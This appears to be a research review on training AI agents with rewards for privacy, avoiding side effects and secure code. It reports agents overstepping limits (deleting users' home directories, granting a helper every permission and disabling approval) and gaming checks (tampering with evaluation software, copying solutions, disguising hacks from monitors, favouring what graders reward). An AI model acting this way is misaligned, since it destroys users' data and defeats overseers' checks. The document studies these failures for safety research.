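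After the agent replies, a second model plays the other party. It has no access to the user's private record. From the conversation, it writes down the private facts it can infer, and a judge compares them with the protected list. Leakage *L* is the severity-weighted share of protected facts that the other party recovered, with partial credit for rough guesses. The judge also scores utility *U*, the reply's progress towards the user's goal, from 0 to 1. The reward is

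*R* = *U* − 0.5*L*.

Suppose a tenant wants to hide a maximum rent (severity 3), a deadline for moving (2) and a fondness for the area (1). If the landlord infers only the maximum rent, *L* is 3/6, or 0.5. If the reply has a utility of 0.67, it earns 0.42. A reply that says nothing useful earns at most 0, so the agent again has a reason to speak.

Huang and colleagues trained three models with GRPO. Their method also taught the models to resist misleading evidence, a problem related to prompt injection. The scores in the table are averages over three training runs and come from a different judge than the one used in training.

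| Model | Leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 57.7% → 19.0% | 52.5% → 59.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 37.0% → 5.6% | 58.1% → 62.8% |
| Marin, 8 billion | 56.6% → 13.0% | 51.5% → 62.5% |

For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 had 11.3% leakage and 65.8% utility without this training. The trained models didn't achieve their results by lying more, as reviewers found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1% of sampled replies, with similar rates before and after training.

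The inference step seems to matter. When the judge instead compared replies directly with the protected list, the trained Qwen model's leakage was 22.6 points higher. That gap may be somewhat inflated, because the other party in the test was the same model that the full method had trained against. Because that model stays fixed during training, Huang and colleagues also tested the trained Qwen and Llama models against Claude Haiku 4.5, which neither had faced. The Qwen and Llama models kept 86.5% and 82.5% of their reductions in leakage, respectively.

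The test scenarios cover the same 27 situations as the training ones, so it is less clear how well the skill carries over to other kinds of task. On PrincipalBench, an outside benchmark of loyalty to a user, the Qwen model's leak rate fell only from 12.0% to 10.2% after training, although its rate of harmful failures fell from 41.7% to 12.0%. When trained agents did leak, they typically added a supporting fact that nobody had asked for while making a legitimate request.

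Huang and colleagues left out cases where the law or an institution requires disclosure, such as reporting earlier refusals on a visa application. An agent trained without such cases gets no practice at recognising facts it must disclose.

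## Rewarding agents for leaving their surroundings intact

An agent that leaks nothing can still cause side effects, which are changes that its task did not call for. While fixing a bug, it may empty a folder, overwrite a colleague's work or switch off a backup that was slowing its tests.

A check of the final answer covers only what the task was supposed to produce, so it misses damage outside the repository and can miss damage inside it. Suppose the user adds three paragraphs to the project's documentation while the agent is working, and the agent deletes them by restoring the old version of the file. Tests rarely check documentation, so the agent still gets its full reward.

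A training procedure could instead record every file before the task and compare the files afterwards. The comparison would show an emptied folder, but it would also show every change the user wanted. To distinguish harmful changes from wanted ones, the procedure needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline affects what the agent learns.

### Changed compared with what?

Suppose a user asks an agent to free disk space by deleting a project's log files from before last year. While the agent works, the user saves a new report in the same folder and a scheduled job empties a cache. One of the old logs is evidence in a legal dispute, and someone has left a note about this in the folder.

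The simplest baseline for measuring damage is the starting state. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete some logs, and while it works, the user adds a report and a cache empties for unrelated reasons. Measured against the starting state, all three changes count as damage, although the user asked for the first and the agent didn't cause the other two. An agent that loses reward for every difference could improve its score by deleting the user's report and refilling the cache.

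Another baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The report would still have appeared and the job would still have emptied the cache, so the agent has no reason to interfere with them. But the agent is still penalized for every deletion it was asked to make. A simulator can produce this baseline by running the same scene again without the agent, but on a live computer it can only be estimated.

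The remaining option is to compare the result with what the user would accept. Only this baseline handles the deletion correctly, because it allows the ordinary logs to be removed but penalizes the loss of the disputed one. A program can't simply record this baseline, so someone has to state the user's wishes, infer them from clues such as the note, or ask. Users may also not know that they would mind losing something until it is gone.

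### Relative reachability

Much of the early research tried to penalise side effects without asking what users want. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, started from the idea that the worst changes are those an agent can't reverse. Let *R*(*x*; *y*) measure how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *y*. It is 0 if the agent can never get there, and closer to 1 the shorter the route. If *s* is the current state, *b* the baseline state and *N* the number of possible states, the penalty is

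*d* = (1/*N*) Σ max(*R*(*b*; *y*) − *R*(*s*; *y*), 0),

where the sum runs over every state *y*. The agent is trained on its task reward minus β · *d*, where β sets how much the penalty matters.

A folder with two files and no backup has four possible states, because each file is either present or gone. If we ignore the length of the routes, an agent that starts with both files can reach all four. After it deletes one file, it can no longer reach two of them, so *d* is 2/4, or 0.5. After it deletes both, it can no longer reach three, so *d* is 0.75. If the agent could restore the files from a backup, it could still reach all four states after deleting them, and *d* would stay at 0.

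The formula penalizes all deletions, including those the user requested. If the task is to delete one of the files, for a reward of 1, the agent receives 1 − 0.5β for doing it. When β is above 2, the agent does better by leaving the folder alone. Doing nothing is the best-known failure of such penalties, and it resembles the empty programs that early static-analysis rewards encouraged. A smaller β avoids the problem here, but it also reduces the penalty for unwanted deletions.

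Krakovna and colleagues used small grid worlds to show how the baseline can go wrong. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a person waiting to eat it. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent with the starting-state baseline has a reason to take it off the belt.

In another, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an agent that uses this outcome as its baseline can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, undoing the effect its designers wanted. The agent with the log files could similarly delete them, collect its reward and restore them from a backup.

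The proposed solution was a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment and takes all earlier actions as given. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it intact, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. But the agent also gains nothing by repairing its own mistakes, such as by restoring a file it wrongly deleted.

### Attainable utility preservation and SafeLife

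Attainable utility preservation (AUP) looks at what the agent could achieve instead of which states it could reach. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) introduced it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. The designers choose *n* auxiliary goals that the agent isn't supposed to pursue. For each goal, *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) estimates how well the agent could do at it after taking action *a* in state *s*, and *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅) how well it could do after waiting. In simple form, the agent's reward for an action is

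*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ · (1/*n*) Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|,

where *R* is the task reward and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If deleting a file lowers the agent's prospects for one goal from 0.8 to 0.1, that goal contributes 0.7 to the sum.

Because AUP uses the absolute value of the change, it also penalizes gains. Suppose the agent copies an administrator's password, and its prospects for the same goal rise from 0.1 to 0.8. The AUP penalty is again 0.7, whereas relative reachability gives no penalty, since no state has become harder to reach. In small grid worlds, Turner and colleagues found that the agent became more careful even when the penalty was based on randomly generated goals. An action that breaks something tends to change the agent's prospects for many goals at once, so the designers didn't have to guess the right ones.

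SafeLife, a test environment by Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), made the problem harder. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent walks around the grid and earns points for tasks such as building patterns in marked places or removing unwanted cells. Other patterns are already there, and one careless move can set off a chain reaction that destroys them. To score side effects, SafeLife compares the grid with how it would have developed without the agent. Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with PPO on the points alone, and the agents became good at their tasks but caused large side effects.

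*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested AUP in SafeLife. With a single randomly generated auxiliary goal, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, with a modest loss in performance. This is the best evidence that such a penalty works outside toy problems, though a SafeLife board is still far simpler than a computer.

Researchers don't appear to have trained language-model agents with either penalty. One obstacle for relative reachability is the number of states. A folder of 1,000 files, each present or gone, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, even ignoring what the files contain. AUP doesn't require listing the states, but it does require a reliable estimate of how every command would affect the agent's ability to achieve each auxiliary goal. It is also unclear whether random goals would be useful on a computer, because they may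 not distinguish a folder of temporary files from one that holds someone's thesis.

### A simulated user who edits the same files

OpenAI has published a much narrower method. The company's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that its Codex coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits a user had made during the task. An agent that finds unfamiliar changes in its files may mistake them for errors and restore the version it remembers. The card also warns that ordinary requests such as "clean the folder" can conceal commands that destroy data.

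OpenAI responded by adding a simulated user to reinforcement learning. While the agent worked on a task, a "user model" made edits that conflicted with the agent's own. The agent received a reward if it finished without reverting the user model's edits.

This avoids the difficult part of the baseline question. The simulated user has just made the edit, so a real user would presumably want to keep it. The procedure can also check for that exact edit at the end, much as FALCON's path-traversal detector looks for a file that a probe has planted. A penalty based on the starting state would have favored reverting the edit, because that brings the files closer to how they began.

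The card doesn't give the size of the reward or explain how OpenAI combined it with the reward for the task. If OpenAI rewarded agents only for not reverting edits, an agent could do well by doing nothing. Keeping an edit is also sometimes wrong. If a user's edit accidentally breaks the function that the agent is supposed to fix, the agent can't both leave the edit alone and make the tests pass.

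In such cases, it makes sense for the agent to ask the user. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same training, along with a new instruction in the prompt of Codex's command-line program that tells the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing. The reward still covers only whether the edits survive.

A later model, GPT-5.5, seems to have improved at the related skill of undoing its own changes without destroying the user's. *GPT-5.5* (2026), a secondhand analysis of the model's launch, reports that the score for this skill, called "perfect reversion", rose from 0.18 to 0.52, while the score for avoiding destructive actions rose from 0.86 to 0.90. Undoing changes is harder than leaving things alone because the agent has to remember which changes were its own, and even GPT-5.5 managed it only about half the time.

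### Keeping the edits and finishing the task

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a more demanding test. The evaluators placed user changes and data where the agent was likely to overwrite them, then measured whether it avoided doing so and whether it also completed the task correctly. GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes, of which Sol is the largest and Luna the smallest.

| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and completed the task |
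|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

Each column is misleading on its own. A model that never touched a file would score 1.00 in the first and 0 in the second, so a high avoidance score may only mean that a model changes few files. A model can't score well in the second column by doing nothing, but that column doesn't separate destructive failures from harmless ones. If the scores are shares of attempts, GPT-5.5 overwrote something in 12% of attempts and left everything intact but failed the task in another 44%. Sol overwrote something in 17% and failed harmlessly in 39%.

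The two models are equal on the combined measure, but Sol destroyed data about 40% more often. That is worse for most users, who can run a failed task again but may not be able to recover an overwritten file. Among the attempts that left everything intact, Sol did slightly better, completing the task in 53%, compared with 50% for GPT-5.5.

The comparison is complicated by a change in method. OpenAI evaluated and deployed its earlier models with extra prompts telling them to be cautious, but it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting even when it had no such prompts, while also making the model more autonomous. OpenAI doesn't explain in the card how this training worked, or whether GPT-5.5's score of 0.88 depended on the prompts. If it did, Sol's score may mean that the training built in this caution fairly successfully. Either way, the smaller models did worse on both measures, and no model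 both completed the task and protected the data in even half of its attempts.

### The file deletions of July 2026

Soon after GPT-5.6's system card appeared on July 9, developers began to report that the model had deleted their files. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes three cases. In one, the developer Joey Kudish said that the model finished the task correctly and then began a clean-up. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* records the investor Matt Shumer's report of losing most of the files in a Mac's home directory, which holds a user's personal files. One of the agent's helpers got the folder's path wrong while reviewing a clean-up, and Shumer stopped it too late.

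Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said on July 16 that OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most often, he said, the user had given the agent full access to the computer, without the sandbox that normally confines it and without auto-review, in which a second model checks risky commands. The agent tried to create a temporary folder by changing HOME, the setting programs use to find the user's home directory. It then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

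Sottiaux called this an "honest mistake" and said that such deletions were extremely rare but unacceptable even in full-access mode. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quotes OpenAI's plans to update the model's instructions, steer more users towards safer permission settings, and add safeguards to the software around the model. These measures do not change the model's weights. A later, unsigned article, Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, says that OpenAI also added reinforcement learning against destructive behaviour, but gives no details.

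### Damage that the reward did not cover

The published conflicting-edits reward would not have penalised these deletions, because it concerns edits that a user makes during the task to files the agent is working on. The home directory mostly contains older files unrelated to the task, and in Kudish's case the task was already over. The agent also slipped while carrying out a reasonable decision to tidy up, whereas reverting a user's edit is a bad decision about whose work to keep, so a model can learn to respect other people's edits without getting better at keeping track of folder names.

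A general penalty would in principle have covered both. Losing a home directory with no backup makes an enormous number of states unreachable, whatever the agent meant to do. But the penalty can only count files that exist in the training environment. If the agent trains in a disposable container with an almost empty home directory, it receives only a small penalty for deleting that directory, even though the same action would do great damage on a real laptop.

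This mistake may also be too rare for training to teach the model much about it. If an agent makes it once in 100,000 tasks, it would appear about once every 195 updates in a training run that scores 512 attempts per update. A sandbox that blocks commands outside the project works the first time, regardless of what the model has learned.

The reports don't show that the reward failed at its purpose, or that GPT-5.6 was more prone to such accidents than earlier models. Nobody has published a rate for either. A user had already complained in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that an earlier version of Codex had deleted large numbers of files outside the project. There was some warning in the GPT-5.6 card, however, which reports that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, including by taking actions nobody had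 asked for, although this was still rare.

### GPT-6 and asking for permission

OpenAI counted destructive actions as one outcome in a broader test of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Agents worked in realistic email, browsing, sales and project-management software. The instructions were ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task had a safe solution. OpenAI ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, meaning instructions about when the agent must stop and get the user's approval. OpenAI had trained Astra to follow such policies and to be careful with consequential actions in general. The table shows how often each outcome occurred.

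| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The policy alone reduced Sol's destructive actions to 0.0%. This is the third baseline in practice, since the agent finds out what the user would accept by asking. The table doesn't show how often the agents interrupted users, and an agent that asked about everything would also score well on safety. These figures also aren't comparable with Sol's 0.83 in the overwriting test, which was built around conflicting edits.

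An essay on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, objects that Astra's advantage in realistic work is only two- to threefold, much smaller than in OpenAI's most striking tests. That figure is right for agents with the confirmation policy, whose overall rate fell from 8.0% to 3.0%. Without the policy, the rate fell more than fivefold.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, simulating the tools' responses. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval, in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's. The smaller GPT-6 Sol improved less, with 42 flags compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol on a similar set. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of attempts, compared with 2.8% for Sol, and this awareness might have made Astra behave better than it would in real use. But when OpenAI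 excluded the tasks where either model showed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

None of the four flagged cases OpenAI describes involved lost files. In one, Astra altered a deployment script so that unreviewed code could go live. In another, the user wanted an hourly helper to repair failing tests, and Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off the approval step. A reward for preserving the user's edits would not penalise the extra permissions. Relative reachability probably would not penalise them either, because the user can withdraw them later. AUP might, since it also counts increases in what an agent can do.

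## What happens when models are trained against these signals

Every reward described so far depends on a check that misses some violations, and training can reinforce the violations it misses. This may lead to overoptimisation, where further training raises the reward while a held-out measure of the intended property stalls or falls.

A policy has three ways to earn a security reward without writing secure code. It can produce nothing useful, as the early ReaL and PurpCode models did, which functional tests soon reveal. It can write working code that passes the detector but still contains the flaw, which only an independent security test will reveal. Or it can interfere with the check, for example by altering the tests, so that the verdict no longer depends on the code. The finished program may then look normal, so developers have to examine the record of what the agent did.

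Few researchers have measured overoptimisation with security rewards. The most direct evidence comes from Le and colleagues' experiments with FALCON. Most other detailed studies concern coding tasks whose tests check only whether the code works.

### Four signals in a repair loop

Le and colleagues first compared four security signals without training anything. The signals were FALCON, which attacks the running program; CodeQL's alerts; the verdict of a model that read the source code; and security tests that an attacker model wrote with expected outputs. GPT-5.4-mini wrote a program for each of CWEval's 119 tasks and revised it until the signal being tested reported no violation or five rounds had passed. After each round, the researchers counted the programs the signal cleared and ran CWEval's own tests, which no signal had access to.

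| Signal | Gain according to the signal | Gain in held-out Func-Sec@1 |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 33.3 points | 25.2 points |
| CodeQL | 5.0 points | 6.7 points |
| Model reading the source code | 16.0 points | none |
| Attacker-written tests | 11.8 points | −1.7 points |

With FALCON, the held-out score rose from 61.3% to 86.6%, a gain of about 30 tasks. The two columns measure slightly different things, because the signals measure only security while Func-Sec@1 also requires working code. Even so, the model judge rated 16 percentage points more programs as secure by the end of training, but the number that were both working and secure did not increase.

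Repeated judging may explain much of that, because the loop stops the first time the judge clears a program. In Le and colleagues' accuracy tests, GPT-5.2 missed 28% of insecure cases when it read source code. If a judge with that error rate examined an insecure program up to five times, and its errors were independent, it would clear the program in 81% of cases even if no revision fixed the flaw. Real errors are not independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but the signal can still improve this way without the code becoming any safer.

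CodeQL's results weren't exaggerated, but it helped with only about eight tasks. It flagged a third of the insecure cases in the accuracy tests, so it would often have given the coding model nothing to fix. The attacker-written tests can reject correct programs, and the coding model may then break a program to pass them. However, the measured loss of 1.7 points amounts to only two tasks and could be due to chance.

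### The same kinds of signal as training rewards

Le and colleagues then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Half of the reward was the share of unit tests passed. The other half came from ReaL's static analyser, SecCodePRM (the learned judge that scores code block by block), FALCON, or the average of two of these. Every configuration trained for 50 passes on the same 655 tasks, with three random seeds. The table shows Func-Sec@1 on 164 held-out tasks, measured by the benchmark's own functional and security tests.

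| Security reward | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| SecCodePRM | 29.46 | 54.50 |
| ReaL's analyser | 38.75 | 57.13 |
| ReaL's analyser and SecCodePRM | 38.01 | 56.89 |
| FALCON | 49.27 | 68.70 |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 51.95 | 77.26 |
| FALCON and ReaL's analyser | 57.25 | 70.87 |

All six rewards rose steadily during training, so those curves alone gave no reason to prefer one reward over another. On the held-out tests, FALCON led the analyser by 11.6 points, or about 19 tasks, at the larger size. At the smaller size, the policies trained on the analyser alone or on SecCodePRM alone eventually got worse on these tests while their rewards kept rising. Le and colleagues describe this as consistent with overoptimisation.

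Ordinary overfitting could be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. A small model that sees the same 655 tasks 50 times may learn those tasks at the expense of new ones, which alone would raise its training reward. But the FALCON policies trained on the same tasks for just as long and ended with much better results.

Averaging the scores from the analyser and SecCodePRM did not improve on the analyser alone. Both infer danger from the text of the code, and code with a flaw that both miss still earns the full reward. Le and colleagues cite earlier research in which using several reward models conservatively reduced overoptimisation. An average is not very conservative, because a high score from one signal partly makes up for a low score from the other.

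Adding FALCON to either the analyser or SecCodePRM helped at both model sizes. When an attack succeeds on a program that the analyser has cleared, the program loses half of its security reward, enough to rank it below a safe alternative. The analyser and SecCodePRM may penalise flaws that the prepared attacks don't reach. The better partner for FALCON depended on model size, and SecCodePRM was the worst reward on its own but part of the best pair at 7 billion parameters. It is therefore hard to predict the best combination from single-signal results.

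### Reasons for caution about FALCON's lead

Le and colleagues were testing their own method, but their set-up didn't obviously disadvantage the alternatives, since they used ReaL's training code and one of the datasets from its original experiments. SecCodePRM had a harder task, because its designers had not used it to train a model to write code.

A more serious problem is that FALCON penalises violations that show up when the code runs, and the held-out security tests count the same kind of violation. Both may miss a flaw that rarely shows up in a run, such as a small difference in response time. The overlap isn't complete, because FALCON's attack scripts came from a model that never saw the tests. Still, a review by security experts or an attack by outsiders would be a more independent check, and it might show a smaller gap between FALCON and the analyser.

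None of the six configurations rewarded unit tests alone, so the comparison ranks the security rewards but does not show how much each added. The policies were also small models writing short programs, so the ranking might not hold for a large agent working in a repository.

The experiment provides an independent check on ReaL's detector, which ReaL's original evaluation lacked. Yao and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model had a joint score of 61.6% on this dataset, with security measured by ReaL's own detector. Le and colleagues' version, trained with GRPO instead of PPO, scored 57.1% on independent tests. The models differ, but the similar scores suggest that the detector did not greatly overstate security at that size.

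### Hacked and clean solutions at Qwen

Functional tests are an easier target than security, and policies exploit them too. *The Verification Horizon* assesses a reward signal by its scalability (whether a developer can produce it cheaply enough for training), faithfulness (how much of the user's intent it reflects) and robustness (whether it stays reliable as the policy improves). Unit tests are scalable and fairly robust but reflect little of the user's intent. Model judges reflect more of it but are easier to exploit. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust, but no developer can hire enough of them to score a training run.

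Le and colleagues' results fit this scheme. The analyser and SecCodePRM take little compute to run but lost much of their value in training. FALCON lost less, but it was practical to run only because the researchers reused one set of attacks per task.

The Qwen Team had removed some opportunities for cheating from its repository tasks by deleting later changes from the project history and cutting network access where a task didn't need it. Its model still tampered with the evaluation software in 8.25% of rollouts. Tampering didn't seem to help, since 41% of those rollouts passed the tests, compared with 60% overall. The model may simply have tampered more often when it was stuck. It retrieved material from an existing solution in 4.32% of rollouts, and 72% of those passed. Because retrieval was associated with higher reward, training would tend to reinforce it.

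In response, the team used a model judge to remove training tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests, and a monitor to watch what the agent did during each rollout. Across three benchmarks of repository repairs, the share of tasks solved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both are shares of all tasks, the total that passed fell from about 69% to 61%, so the better model would have looked worse on test results alone.

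These results cover only functional tests. A monitor that detects tampering would not flag an agent that works honestly but leaves its code open to SQL injection by pasting a customer's name directly into a query.

### Wrong fixes in data that passed the tests

A policy can pass tests with wrong answers without deliberately cheating. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* measured how often tests accept wrong answers. A model wrote patches meant to pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving the problem, and the audit ran each passing patch and the reference fix to compare their behavior. Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference on 22.4% of the tasks. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the attacker, the average was 57.8%. Different behavior isn't always wrong, though. When the audit counted only differences on cases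 that the problem report describes, the rates were 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5.

The audit also examined data that developers had already used to train the model SWE-agent-LM-32B. The training set had 5,016 recorded attempts, each selected because its patch passed the tests. The training was supervised, but passing the tests determined what the model would imitate, much as a reward would. The audit ran 873 patches alongside the reference fix, and 19.4% of them gave a different answer from the reference on a case from the problem report. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. This estimate ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on how the audit combined two reviewers' verdicts, and no person checked the labels.

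The tests in the audit cover functionality, but some of the wrong fixes had security flaws. One patch passed its tests even though it removed the checks that a login service should make before issuing an access token, including the check for an encrypted connection. In a second dataset, where the reviewer judged 5.4% of patches wrong, one patch passed its tests but sent a cookie to every subdomain of a site, despite a setting meant to prevent that.

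It is less clear how much such errors harm a trained model. The audit makes no claim about this, but it cites an experiment on short Python problems in which leaky tests changed the held-out score by only 0.20 points.

### Penalise, discard or repair

In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to handle rollouts flagged by a detector, using 256 small repositories with known loopholes. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO for 160 steps, after supervised training that included examples of hacking.

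Their own method changes the environment and leaves the flagged rollout's reward as it is. A second model proposes a repair, such as making a test file read-only. The system adopts the repair only if the task description stays the same, the hack now fails and a known good solution still passes. It then tries the repair on similar repositories. In the last four rows of the table, hacking is detected with the same automated checks of files and execution.

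| Response to suspected hacking | Hacking during training | Hacking on held-out tasks | Held-out tasks solved in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 83.0% | 21.7% |
| Penalty, model reads reasoning and code | 39.6% | 86.9% | 24.2% |
| Penalty, model reads only code | 0.25% | 0.0% | 39.2% |
| Penalty, automated checks | 0.14% | 0.0% | 38.3% |
| Remove the task | 44.6% | 89.4% | 21.7% |
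| Ignore the rollout | 0.23% | 0.1% | 40.0% |
| Repair the environment | 0.06% | 0.0% | 46.7% |

The penalty based on reasoning and code failed because the policy learned to describe its shortcuts as routine engineering. After step 67, the monitor caught fewer than 1% of the hacks. Hiding the reasoning and comments from the monitor solved that problem, but the monitor then flagged 5.6% of valid solutions as hacks. Because real hacks had become rare, it penalised about 86 valid solutions for each hack it caught.

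Removing tasks did no better than doing nothing, because a single false alarm among a task's 16 attempts was enough to remove it. By step 55, only 5 of the 256 tasks were left.

Repairs are less sensitive to false alarms. If the flagged solution is valid, a repair that makes it fail should also make the known good solution fail, so the system rejects the repair. Lu and colleagues counted 448 false alarms, none of which led to a change. The checks on each repair are necessary because 61.9% of the model-written repair tests in the audit failed on the reference fix. The advantage over ignoring rollouts is less certain than it appears in the table, because the researchers seem to have run each condition only once.

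The timing of repairs also matters. When Lu and colleagues started repairing tasks halfway through a run in which the model had already learned to hack, hacking on the repaired training tasks fell from 88.3% to zero within two steps. But the finished model still hacked 85.7% of the time on unrepaired held-out tasks, so it had mostly just stopped hacking where hacking no longer worked.

One part of the study resembles the problem of hidden flaws. In 32 repositories the files were already secure, but each task had only two or three tests. The system ran passing solutions on new inputs, looked for outputs that disagreed with each other or violated the written task, and added tests where it found them. Hacking fell from 22.3% to 2.1%. A similar comparison might expose the flaw in the customer lookup if one solution crashed on O'Brien and another didn't. However, all of Lu and colleagues' results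 concern whether the code works.

### Why penalties worked in one study and failed in another

*Steering RL Training* compared penalties with ignoring the rollout, also known as screening, on programming problems where a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model could replace the function that tested its answers. Without any intervention, the trained model replaced the function to pass wrong answers about 79% of the time. Penalties suppressed this hacking better than screening did. Penalties from a model judge gave some protection even though the judge was only about 50% accurate during training, but two of the three runs that used the same judge for screening ended in hacking. Inaccurate monitors reduced the model's coding skill under both methods, and the reduction was larger with penalties.

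*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) used the same loophole with ten runs per condition and twice as many training steps, and showed that three runs per condition had been too few. Most runs with a simple penalty now ended in hacking, whether the monitor was a model judge or a probe (a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activity). With probes, screening worked better than the penalty because the policy no longer learned to shift its internal activity away from what the probe detects, though some runs still hacked. Screening brought no benefit with judges.

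Accuracy before training didn't predict which monitors would keep working during it. Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors that gave the correct answer except for random errors 10% or 30% of the time. These did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because random errors contain no pattern to learn. Their arithmetic for the 90% monitor shows why some errors are tolerable. A hack received a reward of 3.5 if the monitor missed it and 0.5 if the monitor caught it, for an average of 0.8. An honest attempt averaged about 1.25, even though only around 35% of attempts succeeded. On these figures, hacking would have the higher average reward if the monitor caught fewer than 75% of hacks, and a real monitor can fall below that level as the policy adapts.

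The same arithmetic suggests that models have less incentive to hack when honest work often succeeds. On easier problems, 60% of unmonitored runs ended in hacking, compared with 100% on the hardest set.

Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking but also increased the policy's incentive to evade the monitor. In the harshest setting, where the penalty was doubled and rose with the monitor's score, 40% of runs collapsed into returning only wrong answers. Using several judges may not help much either. Training a policy against one judge reduced that judge's accuracy by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training also fell by between 30% and 34%. Le and colleagues similarly found that when two signals both read code, the second added nothing.

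None of these monitors checked for vulnerabilities, so the figures don't carry over to security rewards. The same mechanism probably applies, though, since SecCoderX's judge and ReaL's analyser are also fixed monitors with systematic errors. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different remedy, which is to confine what the model learns from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters and delete those parameters after training. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, the method also prevented hacks that the monitors missed.

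### Learning to please the grader

Training might also teach a model to work out what its grader will reward, which is more general than learning a particular hack. Researchers call this reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward hacking with simple examples. An agent in a boat-racing game that spins in circles to collect points is hacking its reward, but it has no concept of a grader. A coding model that could fake its test results, but refrains only because a grader might notice, is seeking reward even though it behaves as its developers intended.

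Behaviour alone can't distinguish that coding model from an honest one. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, therefore changed what models believed about their graders. They took two copies of a model and trained them on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, graders reward a certain coding style and the developer prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary tasks and calculated

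grader gap = (use of the style when the grader likes it) − (use of the style when the grader dislikes it).

If one copy used the style in 80% of its programs and the other in 20%, the gap would be 60 points. Because the developer always wants the opposite of what the grader wants, a model that followed the developer would have a negative gap. As a check, Højmark and colleagues measured a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to hack rewards. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

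They then applied the method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that had no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed near zero. The effect also appeared in a test of honesty, in which the model had to promise not to use a tool it needed for its task. Whether a late version kept the promise depended heavily on whether it believed graders reward honesty or finished work. The early version's behaviour depended on this much less.

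A model trained with a security reward might learn to write parameterised queries only when its code seems likely to be checked. It could then score well on the reward and on held-out tests, since both look like grading, and still write careless code when there is no sign of a check. The security studies described here did not test for this.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) tries to explain why such traits spread, using a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates the idea with a small simulation of GRPO. The reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a trait that happened to correlate with quality also became more common. Suppose attempts that mention the grader receive an average reward of 0.8 and the others receive 0.6.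 Training will produce more mentions of the grader, even if the mentions do nothing to raise the reward. If no attempt ever mentions the grader, training cannot reinforce the behavior.

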